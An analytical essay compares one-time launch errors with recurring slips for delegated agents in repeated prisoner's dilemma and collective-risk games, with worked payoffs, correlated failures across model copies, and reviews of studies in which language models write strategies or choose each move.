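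Errors enter in three places. Someone who means to help fails to do so with probability *m*, observers mistake a refusal for help with probability *q*, and the population assigns the wrong reputation with probability *a*. Helping is worthwhile only if it improves a person's reputation enough to repay the cost. Each error weakens the link between meaning to help and being considered good, by a factor of 1 − *m*, 1 − *q* or 1 − 2*a*. Under Stern Judging, a good reputation is worth one extra benefit *b* in the long run, so the rule is stable if

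*b*/*c* > 1 / [(1 − *m*)(1 − *q*)(1 − 2*a*)]

Failures to help and misreadings have the same effect on the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation. If either has a probability of 10 per cent and there are no other errors, the benefit must be at least 1.11 times the cost. If both have that probability, the benefit must be at least about 1.23 times the cost. A wrong reputation does more harm at the same rate, since it alone raises the minimum ratio to 1.25.

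This symmetry has limits. The model considers only failed attempts to help and refusals that look like help, not the opposite errors. The formula also holds for only two of the "leading eight", a group of reputation rules that can sustain cooperation. Under some of the others, the value of a good reputation depends on the errors, and failures to help and misreadings affect it differently.

The most important assumption is that everyone shares the same reputations. If observers misread a refusal as help, the whole population agrees on a wrong record and treats the person accordingly. The assumption would fit delegates that all consult one ledger, but not delegates that each keep their own.

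When agents keep separate records, a single misreading can spread. Suppose Carol wrongly thinks Dan is bad and refuses to help him. Eve, who knows Dan is good, considers Carol bad, while anyone who shares Carol's view of Dan approves of Carol. If Eve then refuses to help Carol, people will disagree about Eve as well. Strict rules such as Stern Judging fail to sustain cooperation once such disagreements arise, according to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025). *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) describes earlier simulations in which none of the leading eight rules, strict or not, achieved cooperation when people made errors and judged others privately, although all eight can tolerate errors when reputations are public.

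## The same mistakes made once or spread over the game

The theory of noisy repeated games mostly concerns recurring errors, and the 2024 model of delegation compares one-time and recurring errors only in a group game. The simple calculations below compare the two on one scale, first in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then in the collective-risk dilemma. The error rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often principals launch the wrong agent in either game.

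### A permanent defector launched by mistake

Ann and Bob each want a tit-for-tat delegate. Each has an independent probability *d* of launching an agent that always defects instead. The agents make no mistakes after launch, and the game is so long that the first few rounds hardly affect the average payoff. If only Ann makes the mistake, the game starts like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
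| Ann's agent (always defects) | D | D | D | D |
| Bob's agent (tit-for-tat) | C | D | D | D |

Only the first two moves of Ann's agent are wrong. From round three on, tit-for-tat would also have defected, because Bob's agent defected in the previous round. But by then both agents are defecting, and each principal gets 1 point per round for the rest of the game.

Both launches go right with probability (1 − *d*)², and each principal then gets 3 points per round. In every other case each gets 1 in the long run, so the average payoff is

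3(1 − *d*)² + 1 − (1 − *d*)² = 1 + 2(1 − *d*)²

If each principal has a probability *d* of mistakenly picking a permanent defector at launch instead of a tit-for-tat agent, the long-run average payoff is 1 + 2(1 − *d*)², or about 2.96 when *d* = 0.01. Recurring errors do far more damage. Two tit-for-tat agents whose moves sometimes flip average only 2.25 in the long run, and launch errors do equal harm only when *d* is about 0.21. In a long enough game, principals could pick a permanent defector one time in five and still do slightly better than with tit-for-tat agents that slip once in a hundred moves.

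The losses are spread differently across pairs, though. At the break-even point, 62.5 per cent of pairs lose nothing and the rest earn 1 point per round. When errors recur, every pair's earnings drift towards 2.25 points per round.

The figure of 0.21 depends on the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* describes as the most common in the literature. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, recurring errors would bring the average down to 2, and *d* would have to be about 0.29 to do as much harm.

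A permanent defector is also a harsh example of a specification error. Tit-for-tat has three settings: its opening move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection. If one of them is wrong and the partner plays tit-for-tat correctly, the result depends on which one it is:

- With the wrong opening move, the two agents take turns defecting, and each principal averages 2.5.
- With the wrong response to cooperation, the agent defects from round two onwards, and each principal soon gets 1.
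- With the wrong response to defection, the agent always cooperates, and each principal gets 3.

If each setting has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the average payoff is about 2.95, almost the same as with a 1 per cent chance of launching a permanent defector.

### When the agents can repair slips

The gap between the timings is large because tit-for-tat cannot recover from a slip. For strategies that do recover, which timing is worse depends on how much the pair loses from one slip and how much it loses per round when one of its agents always defects.

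| Both principals want | Points lost per slip | Points lost per round with one defector | Payoff each, 1% of moves flipped | Payoff each, 1% of launches wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No limit | 4 | 2.25 | 2.96 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 4 | 2.98 | 2.96 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 2.5 | 2.95 | 2.98 |

If two agents each slip in 1 per cent of rounds, the pair averages 0.02 slips per round. If each agent instead has a 1 per cent chance of being launched as a permanent defector, the pair has roughly a 0.02 chance of containing one. Under generous tit-for-tat, the pair loses on average about 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points per round in either case, or 0.03 points per agent.

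With any of the three repairs, the gap between the timings is at most about 0.03 points per round, compared with about 0.7 for plain tit-for-tat. The choice of strategy therefore matters more than whether a 1 per cent error rate applies to launches or to moves.

### How a short game reverses the ranking

Even for tit-for-tat, recurring errors are worse only if the game lasts long enough. After a slip, two tit-for-tat agents score a combined 5 points per round instead of 6, so a slip in the first round of an *n*-round game lowers their combined score by *n* points, and one in the last round lowers it by 1. If an agent slips with probability *e* per move, its slips together lower the combined score by about *e* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points.

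A permanent defector lowers the pair's combined score by 1 point in round one, when its partner still cooperates, and by 4 points in every later round. The expected loss from a launch error is therefore about *d*(4*n* − 3). Both formulas leave out the small chance of two errors in one game.

With equal error rates, the costs match when *n*(*n* + 1)/2 = 4*n* − 3, which happens at *n* = 1 and *n* = 6. In a one-round game, a permanent defector and a single slip are the same thing. In games of two to five rounds the launch error costs more, and from seven rounds onwards recurring errors do. The exact average payoffs per round, including games with several errors, are:

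| Rounds | 1% of moves flipped | 1% of launches wrong | Launch error rate that does as much harm as 1% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.980 | 2.970 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 2.965 | 2.965 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.945 | 2.963 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2.615 | 2.960 | 10% |
| No limit | 2.250 | 2.960 | 21% |

The break-even rate therefore ranges from below 1 per cent to 21 per cent, depending only on the length of the game.

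An uncertain ending also lowers payoffs. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, derives the exact payoff to two tit-for-tat players who sometimes misread each other, in a game with a fixed chance of continuing after each round. A misreading affects tit-for-tat's next move just as a slip would, so the formula also covers slips from round two onwards. At a 1 per cent error rate, it gives about 2.91 points per round when games last ten rounds on average and 2.53 when they last a hundred. Both figures are lower than for games of fixed length, because some games run much longer than average and leave more time for back-and-forth retaliation. By this formula, the two timings do equal harm when games last a little over four rounds on average.

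### Forgiveness and the permanently faulty partner

Forgiving a slip restores cooperation, but forgiving a permanent defector never does.

A generous tit-for-tat agent cooperates with a constant defector in one round out of three. It gets 0 in those rounds and 1 in the others, an average of about 0.67. The defector gets 5 when the agent cooperates and 1 when it doesn't, an average of about 2.33. With plain tit-for-tat, both agents average close to 1, because tit-for-tat cooperates only in the first round.

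If Ann launches a defector by mistake, Bob's generous agent raises the pair's combined payoff from 2 points per round to 3, but the benefit goes to Ann, who made the mistake. Her loss falls from 2 points per round to 0.67, while Bob's rises from 2 to 2.33.

Win-stay, lose-shift is even more vulnerable. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes its weakness against unconditional defectors, and here it averages 0.5 while the defector averages 3. Ann would then earn exactly what she would have earned with a correctly launched agent, so she could not tell from her own results that she had made a mistake.

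How much forgiveness is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of fault occurs. Suppose a principal is choosing between plain and generous tit-for-tat. Some of her partners are faulty and always defect, the rest use the same strategy as she does, and 1 per cent of moves are flipped. In a long game, generosity gains her about 0.72 points per round with a partner who uses her strategy and loses her about 0.33 with one who always defects. Generosity is the better choice until the share of permanent defectors reaches just under 70 per cent.

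In a ten-round game the advantage of generosity is much smaller. Two generous agents average about 2.98 points per round and two plain ones about 2.94, a gain of 0.03, but against a permanent defector the generous agent scores about 0.30 less than the plain one. Generosity therefore stops raising the average score once a little under 10 per cent of partners are permanent defectors. A designer who knows that interactions will be short should forgive less, because an unpunished defector does harm from the first round, while the feud that forgiveness prevents has little time to develop.

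A test with copies of the same agent under noise would show only the benefit of forgiving. Neill, who studied players taking turns, proposed testing whether a strategy can cooperate with its own copy when moves sometimes go wrong, whether it can resist a constant defector, and whether it can exploit a constant cooperator. None of the common strategies with short memories passed all three tests, but a class of strategies with longer memories, which Neill called Firm Pavlov, passed them all.

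Agents can also leave a faulty partner. A badly launched delegate closely resembles what biologists call a "phenotypic defector", an individual that has a genetic basis for cooperation but can only defect. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* simulated populations in which individuals helped others according to their reputation. Adding phenotypic defectors increased cooperation somewhat, but letting individuals choose their partners increased it far more, from about 52 per cent to 96 per cent. The simulations with partner choice contained no phenotypic defectors, so they are only indirect evidence that choosing partners would protect a principal from someone else's launch error.

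### Six agents and an exact target

In the collective-risk dilemma, the harm depends more on whether the payments reach the group's target than on how agents respond to one another. Six principals each want an agent that pays 2 units in every round, for a total of exactly 120. Errors are independent, and nobody corrects them.

With wrong moves, each of the group's 60 payments has a 10 per cent chance of being 0 or 4 instead, with both equally likely. The group succeeds if it overpays at least as often as it underpays. Overpayments and underpayments are equal in number about 17 per cent of the time, and the remaining 83 per cent is split evenly between surplus and shortfall, so the group reaches the target about 58 per cent of the time.

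When the error is launching the wrong agent, each principal has a 10 per cent chance of launching one of the other four ready-made agents, all equally likely. The group usually fails only if someone launches always-0. The chance that nobody does is 0.975⁶, or about 86 per cent. In almost another 2 per cent of groups, someone launches always-0 but always-4 agents make up for it, so the success rate is about 88 per cent.

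Part of this advantage comes from the set of agents available, because choosing a reciprocal or compensatory agent by mistake does no harm here. If always-0 and always-4 were the only wrong choices, the success rate would fall to 79 per cent.

Another way to remove the advantage is to equalise the number of wrong moves. With the full menu, a 10 per cent launch error causes an average of about three wrong payments per group, compared with six when 10 per cent of moves go wrong. Halving the per-move error rate to 5 per cent makes the averages match, but the success rate with per-move errors rises only to 62 per cent.

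| | Wrong moves, 5% per move | Wrong agents, 10% per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong payments per group | 3 | About 3 |
| Groups with no wrong payments | 5% | 74% |
| Success rate among the other groups | 60% | 53% |
| Overall success rate | 62% | 88% |

The remaining difference comes from how the errors are distributed across groups. A wrong agent makes up to ten wrong payments in one group, and most other groups have none, while independent slips occur in almost every group. Among groups with any wrong payments, those with a wrong agent are slightly less likely to succeed.

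The contrast would be sharper if errors could only reduce payments. If every wrong payment were 0, a group with a 10 per cent error rate per move would succeed only when all 60 payments were right, which happens about 0.2 per cent of the time. If every wrong launch were always-0, the group would succeed whenever all six launches were right, which happens 53 per cent of the time at the same error rate per launch.

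### A margin helps with slips first

These results depend on the group having nothing to spare. Suppose the agents still aim to pay 120 in total, but the target is lower. With the original 10 per cent error rates and the full menu, the chances of success are:

| Target | Margin | Wrong moves | Wrong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 58% | 88% |
| 116 | 4 | 85% | 88% |
| 114 | 6 | 93% | 88% |
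| 110 | 10 | 99% | 88% |
| 100 | 20 | Almost 100% | 99% |

A margin of 6 units, one per member, is enough to reverse the ranking. Slips in opposite directions largely cancel, so a group rarely ends up more than a few payments short. An agent that always pays 0 leaves the fund 20 units short, and a margin below 20 doesn't help unless another agent overpays.

A group can create a margin without changing the target, for instance by having three members each plan to pay 4 instead of 2 in one round. With 10 per cent of moves going wrong and a 90 per cent risk of loss, this raises each member's expected payoff from about 12 units to nearly 18, although it costs an average of 1 unit per member. Against wrong agents, the same precaution mostly wastes money. Huynh and colleagues found that real groups of language models that overpaid could absorb a partner's missed payment, while groups that paid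 exact fair shares failed when a partner missed one.

Much of the advantage of delegation in Terrucha and colleagues' model therefore exists because fair strategies aim for exactly 120. If they aimed slightly higher, people playing for themselves would lose far fewer games because of slips, but principals who launched always-0 by mistake would do just as much harm.

### One fault in all six seats

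It is natural to assume that errors are independent when six people each choose an agent, but less so when all six use the same template or when one company configures an agent and supplies it to everyone. In the extreme case, the error is drawn once at launch for the whole group, so there is a 10 per cent probability that all six principals get the same wrong agent.

Six copies of any agent except always-0 reach the target, so the group's success rate rises from 88 per cent to 97.5 per cent.

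Sharing the error helps because any one member can make a group with an exact target fail, and six separate launches give always-0 six chances to appear, compared with one in a shared launch. But a group that fails with a shared error has collected nothing, while one that fails with independent errors has typically collected 100 of the 120 units. This difference would matter a lot in any project where partial funding has some value.

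The pattern of failures across many groups changes even more:

| Who shares a launch error | Average number of failures per 1,000 groups | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 125 | Between about 100 and 150 groups fail |
| The six members of each group | 25 | Between about 10 and 40 groups fail |
| All 6,000 principals | 25 | No groups fail, but there is a 2.5% chance that all 1,000 do |

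The last two rows have the same average. An insurer or regulator could plan for 25 failures in a thousand, but not for a small chance that every group fails on the same day.

Sharing an error stops being an advantage once a group can reach its target despite one faulty member. With a target of 100, independent launch errors cause a group to fail about 0.8 per cent of the time, because failure requires at least two always-0 agents. Shared errors still cause failure 2.5 per cent of the time, about three times as often. A margin or a backup agent protects a group against one member's fault only if the other members don't have the same fault.

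Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the majority output counts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of versions if each version rarely fails and failures are independent. In 1986, the Knight–Leveson experiment tested whether failures are independent, using 27 programmers from two universities who worked from the same specification without communicating. Most programs failed on some inputs, and they failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. People with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way, and an ambiguous specification can mislead everyone. Principals who configure delegates from the same confusing form could make matching mistakes for the same reasons, even if none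 copies another.

Language models can share errors for other reasons. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had agents based on small language models answer questions about common misconceptions and trade on their answers. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B had a pairwise error correlation ρ of about 0.70, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that the copies are always wrong together. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent agents:

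effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Ten copies count as about 1.4 independent agents, and six as about 1.3. Adding copies hardly helps because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.43, where ρ is the correlation between copies. Across four model families the correlation was 0.40, so six agents count as two independent ones.

Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step alone raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44 without lowering accuracy. The questions may exaggerate how much models have in common because they test misconceptions that appear in all the models' training data. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces error, so it does not directly give the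 chance that a group misses its target.

In a simple model, all six principals share one launch with probability ρ and otherwise launch their agents independently. Their launch errors then have a pairwise correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0.70, as for the Llama copies, the success rate with a target of 120 is 0.7 × 97.5 + 0.3 × 87.5, or about 94.5 per cent. The chance that all six agents pay nothing is 1.75 per cent, compared with about one in four billion if the launches were independent.

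Choosing different suppliers only partly helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that consensus among copies can look reliable when they have all failed on the same input. A principal checking a shared configuration would learn more by running one copy against partners that behave differently than by watching six copies agree.

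## Strategies written once by language models and played with noise

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a complete strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategy becomes a computer program, which then plays without further help from the model. In some matches, every move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping. This design separates faults in the program, which exist before the first round, from errors during play, which are only the flips that the experimenters add.

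### From an instruction to a program

The two models were ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best of 2024 and are now history. The researchers asked each of them for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt:

- The default prompt explains the game and asks for a strategy.
- The refine prompt also has the model criticise its first attempt and rewrite it.
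- The prose prompt describes a situation with the same incentives, such as trade talks between diplomats, and mentions the game only once the model has a plan.

Each combination of model, prompt style and attitude produced 25 strategies. ChatGPT-4o turned all of them into code, including the ones Claude had written.

Matches last 1,000 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With noise, about 100 of each program's moves flip in a match. Most of the cooperative and neutral programs start by cooperating and then behave much like tit-for-tat, which recovers poorly from flipped moves.

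### What noise cost cooperative programs

The table gives the average payoff per round when two cooperative programs by the same model met:

| Model | Prompt | No noise | 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Default | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refine | 2.86 | 2.05 |
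| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prose | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Two players who always mean to cooperate average 2.89 points when 10 per cent of their moves flip. The flips themselves lower the average by only 0.11 points, so any further loss comes from how the programs react. At the same error rate, pairs of generous tit-for-tat players average 2.74, win-stay, lose-shift players 2.60 and plain tit-for-tat players 2.25. ChatGPT-4o's programs scored within the range of the strategies that recover from errors. Claude's programs scored lower than plain tit-for-tat with the default and refine prompts.

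Willis and colleagues conclude from Claude's average payoffs of about 2 that roughly half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. This estimate is slightly too high. When 10 per cent of moves flip, only one player defects in at least 18 per cent of rounds, so with an average payoff of about 2, at most about 42 per cent of rounds can end in mutual defection.

Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, which ChatGPT-4o's did not, and this may have contributed. A player who suffers an accidental defection falls 5 points behind and stays behind until the opponent accepts a loss by the same margin in another round. A strategy that gets tougher when behind would keep responding to a slip long after it happened. The researchers did not test this explanation. They suggest that the prose prompt helped because Claude allowed for accidents better when it thought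 about a realistic situation.

### Which attitude took over

The researchers used a Moran process to see which attitude would spread. In a population of 12, a player is chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and a copy of it replaces a random player. This repeats until all players have the same attitude. They ran the process 100 times for each condition. Some populations began with four players of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind. If all attitudes earned the same payoff, aggression would prevail in a third of the balanced populations and two-thirds of the mostly aggressive ones.

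In balanced populations, noise raised the share of aggressive takeovers for both models and all three prompts. The share ranged from 4 to 19 per cent without noise and from 15 to 37 per cent with it.

Yet aggressive programs still earned no more than cooperative ones against any type of opponent. With the refine prompt, Claude's aggressive programs averaged 2.03 points per round across the three types of opponent, both with and without noise, while noise lowered its cooperative programs' average from 2.54 to 2.06. When payoffs are that close, chance largely decides which attitude takes over, and the three attitudes won 37, 34 and 29 per cent of the runs.

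Willis and colleagues give a different explanation, which is that noise can mask aggression. Without noise, a defection that breaks a run of mutual cooperation must be deliberate, but with noise it might be an accident, so the other player has less reason to retaliate. This explanation best fits the results from the prose prompt, where both models' aggressive programs earned more with noise than without it.

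### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's Gemini models, 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model coded its own strategies this time, and each condition had 500 runs instead of 100. With the default prompt, aggression took over this often:

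| Model | Balanced, no noise | Balanced, noise | Mostly aggressive, no noise | Mostly aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Noise also increased aggressive takeovers with the other two prompts, for every model and both starting populations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt, the rate rose from 2 to 24 per cent in one starting population and from 12 to 60 per cent in the other. These increases are large, but the rates remain below the one-third and two-thirds expected by chance. A cooperative minority usually stopped an aggressive majority from taking over when there was no noise, but usually failed to when there was.

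With Gemini 2.5 Flash, aggressive programs took over in 77 per cent of the mostly aggressive populations under the prose prompt and 73 per cent under the refine prompt. Both figures are higher than chance would give, so aggressive programs had an advantage there.

With 500 runs, sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so chance in the Moran process cannot explain a rise from 2 to 24 per cent. But all 500 runs use the same 25 strategies per attitude, so more runs would not show what a different 25 would do. Zúñiga Bolívar limits the conclusions to the strategies tested.

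The noisy matches also seem to have used different programs from the noiseless ones. A correction to the study mentions separate "noise-aware" sets of strategies, and since the study follows the 2025 protocol, the earlier results probably came from separate sets too. Comparing noisy and noiseless matches would then mix the effect of the flipped moves with the effect of any changes the models made when told about noise. Knight and colleagues avoided this problem by flipping the moves of old tournament programs without changing their code.

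### Whether newer models cope better

One of the study's hypotheses was that newer models would be more robust to noise. In balanced populations, noise reduced the share of cooperative takeovers by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference is not statistically significant (*z* ≈ 0.9, *p* ≈ 0.4), mainly because the figure for the older model comes from only 100 runs per condition. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the evidence suggestive and did not rerun the older model.

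Even this may overstate how well the newer model did, because the measure leaves out neutral strategies, which behave almost exactly like cooperative ones. With the refine prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative takeovers hardly changed under noise, but its neutral takeovers fell from 38 to 30 per cent and its aggressive ones rose from 23 to 29 per cent. On average, aggressive takeovers rose by 17 points for the newer Claude and 12 for the older one, although sampling error could explain that gap too.

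The results for OpenAI's models don't support the hypothesis either. Noise reduced cooperative takeovers by an average of 15 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 6 for ChatGPT-4o.

The study did establish a difference between models in matches without noise. With the default prompt, aggression took over in 14 per cent of balanced populations for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in about 2 per cent for each of the other models, a gap far too large to be sampling error. Each model did both the planning and the coding, so either could have caused the difference.

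### Faults removed before play

None of these results shows what happens when a model writes a broken program. When Willis and colleagues found a bug, they fixed it by hand if they could tell what the code was meant to do, and otherwise replaced the strategy with a newly generated one. Zúñiga Bolívar replaced any program that raised an error when run, until there were 25 working programs for each attitude.

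Fixing or discarding faulty programs makes sense in a study of how models choose strategies rather than how well they code. But it biases the comparison between the two timings, because the experiments set implementation errors at a severe 10 per cent per move while removing many of the worst specification errors. A principal whose delegate crashes in round one, or defects where it should cooperate, has nobody to replace it before the match counts. The number of programs that had to be fixed or discarded would be a useful first estimate of the error rate per launch.

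The first version of the 2026 study had a specification error. Two sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro strategies contained 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75, which affected every run that used them. Zúñiga Bolívar later generated complete sets and repeated the runs, and the conclusions about the hypotheses did not change.

A program can run without bugs and still have a poor strategy. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025) reports a tournament in which programs bid against each other for delivery jobs. The researchers tested and debugged the 40 programs written by language models, but left the students' programs as they were and counted every crash as a loss. Students still took the top five places, and very simple baseline programs beat 33 of the 40 model-written ones. The tournament was competitive and didn't test cooperation.

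### Faults left in

In a later paper, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models write 512 strategies for each of two attitudes, collective and exploitative, and played them in groups of up to 256. They still replaced code that failed their safety and operating tests, but left incorrect logic in place so that the results would reflect what the models had written.

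One of the games was a variant of the collective-risk dilemma in which every round has its own target. If at least half the group cooperates, everyone gets 2 points, and anyone who defects keeps 1 more. GPT 5 Mini's strategies did very badly in groups of 16 or more, partly because some relied on a rota. For example, a strategy might assign even-numbered players to cooperate in even-numbered rounds, and defect to punish any who didn't. The prompt had ruled out such schedules because players could not communicate to agree on one.

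This is a specification error in working code, and it can spoil every round of the game. Unusually, it would be harmless if all the players followed the same rota, because exactly half of them would cooperate each round and the group would always reach its target. The damage comes from mixing players who follow a rota with players who don't. In a revised version of the experiment, each program receives only the number of others who cooperated and has no player number, so it has nothing to base this kind of rota on.

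The same experiment suggests that a principal's instruction can easily produce a strategy the principal didn't intend. Asking Mistral 7b, a small model, for an exploitative strategy instead of a collective one made almost no difference to the program's behaviour. For larger models, the choice of word mattered. The revised version used several words for each attitude, and one of its games was a shared fishery, where players harvest a stock that regrows. In that game, for all three models tested, strategies requested as "collective" resembled the selfish ones more than they resembled those requested as "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial". A principal who wanted cooperation and asked for a "collective" strategy could therefore get one closer to a selfish strategy.

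Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of more successful users. In groups of 64, an exploitative attitude came out ahead in every run of all three games, and the final populations captured between 5 and 20 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. Cooperation can therefore collapse even when agents do what their users asked. Because moves in this experiment do not flip, it cannot show whether faulty logic or noise does more harm. Researchers would need to play the same programs with and without repairs to their logic, and with and without flipped moves.

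### Inspecting a program before launch

A principal can read, test and reject a fixed program before the first round. Both groups led by Willis give this as a reason to ask models for whole strategies rather than single moves.

In the revised 2026 experiment, an OpenAI model wrote one strategy when asked for a "benevolent" approach to a public goods game, in which each contribution is doubled and shared equally among the group. The strategy cooperates in the first round, and after that only if at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. In a group of four copies, one or two accidental defections in a round do not change what the copies do next. But if three defect by accident in the same round, all four defect in the next, and they keep defecting until errors make at least two cooperate in the same round.

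Testing would probably miss this collapse. If 10 per cent of moves flip, at least three of four cooperators defect by mistake in the same round only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the collapse would appear in about 7 per cent of 20-round games. Anyone who reads the rule carefully can find the problem without running any games.

Language models can do some of this reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84 per cent when the researchers also scrambled all the other names. Models were less accurate on programs that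 make random choices.

Running a program answers such a narrow question more reliably than predicting what the program will do, and this is how Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers. But tests cover only the situations that someone thinks to try. The 2026 experiment compared programs by running them through every possible history of a four-player, five-round game, 50 times each to allow for random choices, which would be impossible for a match of 1,000 rounds.

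A principal can still test how a program handles noise before launch by playing it against copies of itself and other programs, with some moves flipped. A few such matches would have exposed the weakness of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies. The result would hold for the real game if the partners and error rate were similar, because the same program would be playing. A model that chooses each move afresh might play differently than it did in the test, even under similar conditions.

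## Language models that choose every move in a collective-risk game

Huynh and colleagues tested agents that make a new decision for each move in the ten-round fund that Terrucha and colleagues modelled in 2024. They ran 3,950 games with one model from each of five companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. A company might plausibly run models like these in large numbers, though they are not the most capable of late 2026.

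The risk of loss after a missed target ranged from 0% to 100%. Some groups had six copies of one model, some had one model and five scripted partners, and others mixed two models. In each round, every agent received a new prompt with the rules, its remaining money and a list of all past payments, but not the fund's running total. It had no memory of its earlier reasoning.

### A payment missing in the last round

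These are the results for six copies of the same model, with ten games at each of eleven risk levels:

| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Average payment at other risks | Target reached at other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 34.8 | 100% |

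Qwen agents contributed 2 units in 99 per cent of their decisions in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, 95 per cent of them contributed nothing. Their groups reached the target in 2 of 110 games, but would have reached it in all 110 if every agent had repeated its contribution from round nine.

The last payment is almost always worth making if the rest of the group pays. Suppose an agent has paid 18 units so far and the fund needs 2 more units from each member. If the agent pays, it keeps 20 for certain. If it doesn't, it has 22 but loses them with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 22(1 − *p*). Paying is better whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and every positive risk level in the experiment is above that. At a risk of 90 per cent, skipping the payment lowers the agent's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2.

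With six copies, no single agent can prevent the failure. The fund usually holds 108 units after nine rounds, and one agent can add at most 4. If the other five are about to skip, the sixth only loses money by paying. The fault also can't be corrected, because it happens in round ten, the last round. If an agent missed a payment in round five, the others would see it and have five rounds to make it up.

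It is unclear why Qwen skips the last payment. Doing so resembles defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting does earn a player more, and people also tend to contribute less towards the end of repeated public goods games. Qwen skipped about as often when its payment was needed as when the others' fair shares would fill the fund without it, so it seems to respond to the round number rather than the amount in the fund.

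Qwen may also have added up the payments wrongly. An agent can work out the total from the list, since 89 per cent of Claude's agents paid nothing in round ten when the fund was already full, compared with 12 per cent when it was not. Showing Qwen the running total would be an easy way to test this explanation, but none of the experiment's prompts included it.

### Noise or a wrong setting

Qwen's fault has features of both kinds of error. Like noise, it recurs during play, in a decision the model makes afresh in every game. Across all rounds, about 10 per cent of Qwen's moves are wrong, the same rate as the noise that Willis and colleagues added to their matches. But nearly all the wrong moves come in round ten and go in the same direction, as they would if a fixed program had a wrong setting for that round.

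Randomness in Qwen's output does not explain why its agents paid nothing in the last round. Huynh and colleagues repeated some games with the temperature, which controls this randomness, set to zero, and 93 per cent of the agents still paid nothing in that round.

The regularity of the error matters when a single missed payment makes the group miss its target. If a faulty agent played with five others that always pay 2, and had a 10 per cent chance of skipping each payment, it would make all ten payments in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of games, and those groups would succeed. An agent that always skips its tenth payment misses the same number on average, but its group fails in every game.

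Grok's first payment varied at random and had lasting effects. Beside scripted partners, it opened with 4 units in 103 of 200 games and with 2 in the rest, although all the opening prompts at a given risk level were the same. It then mostly repeated its first payment, and its total averaged 38 units when it opened with 4 and 23 when it opened with 2. The opening move explains 74 per cent of the variation in its totals. The random variation in round one in effect determined which of two agents played the game, much as a launch error would.

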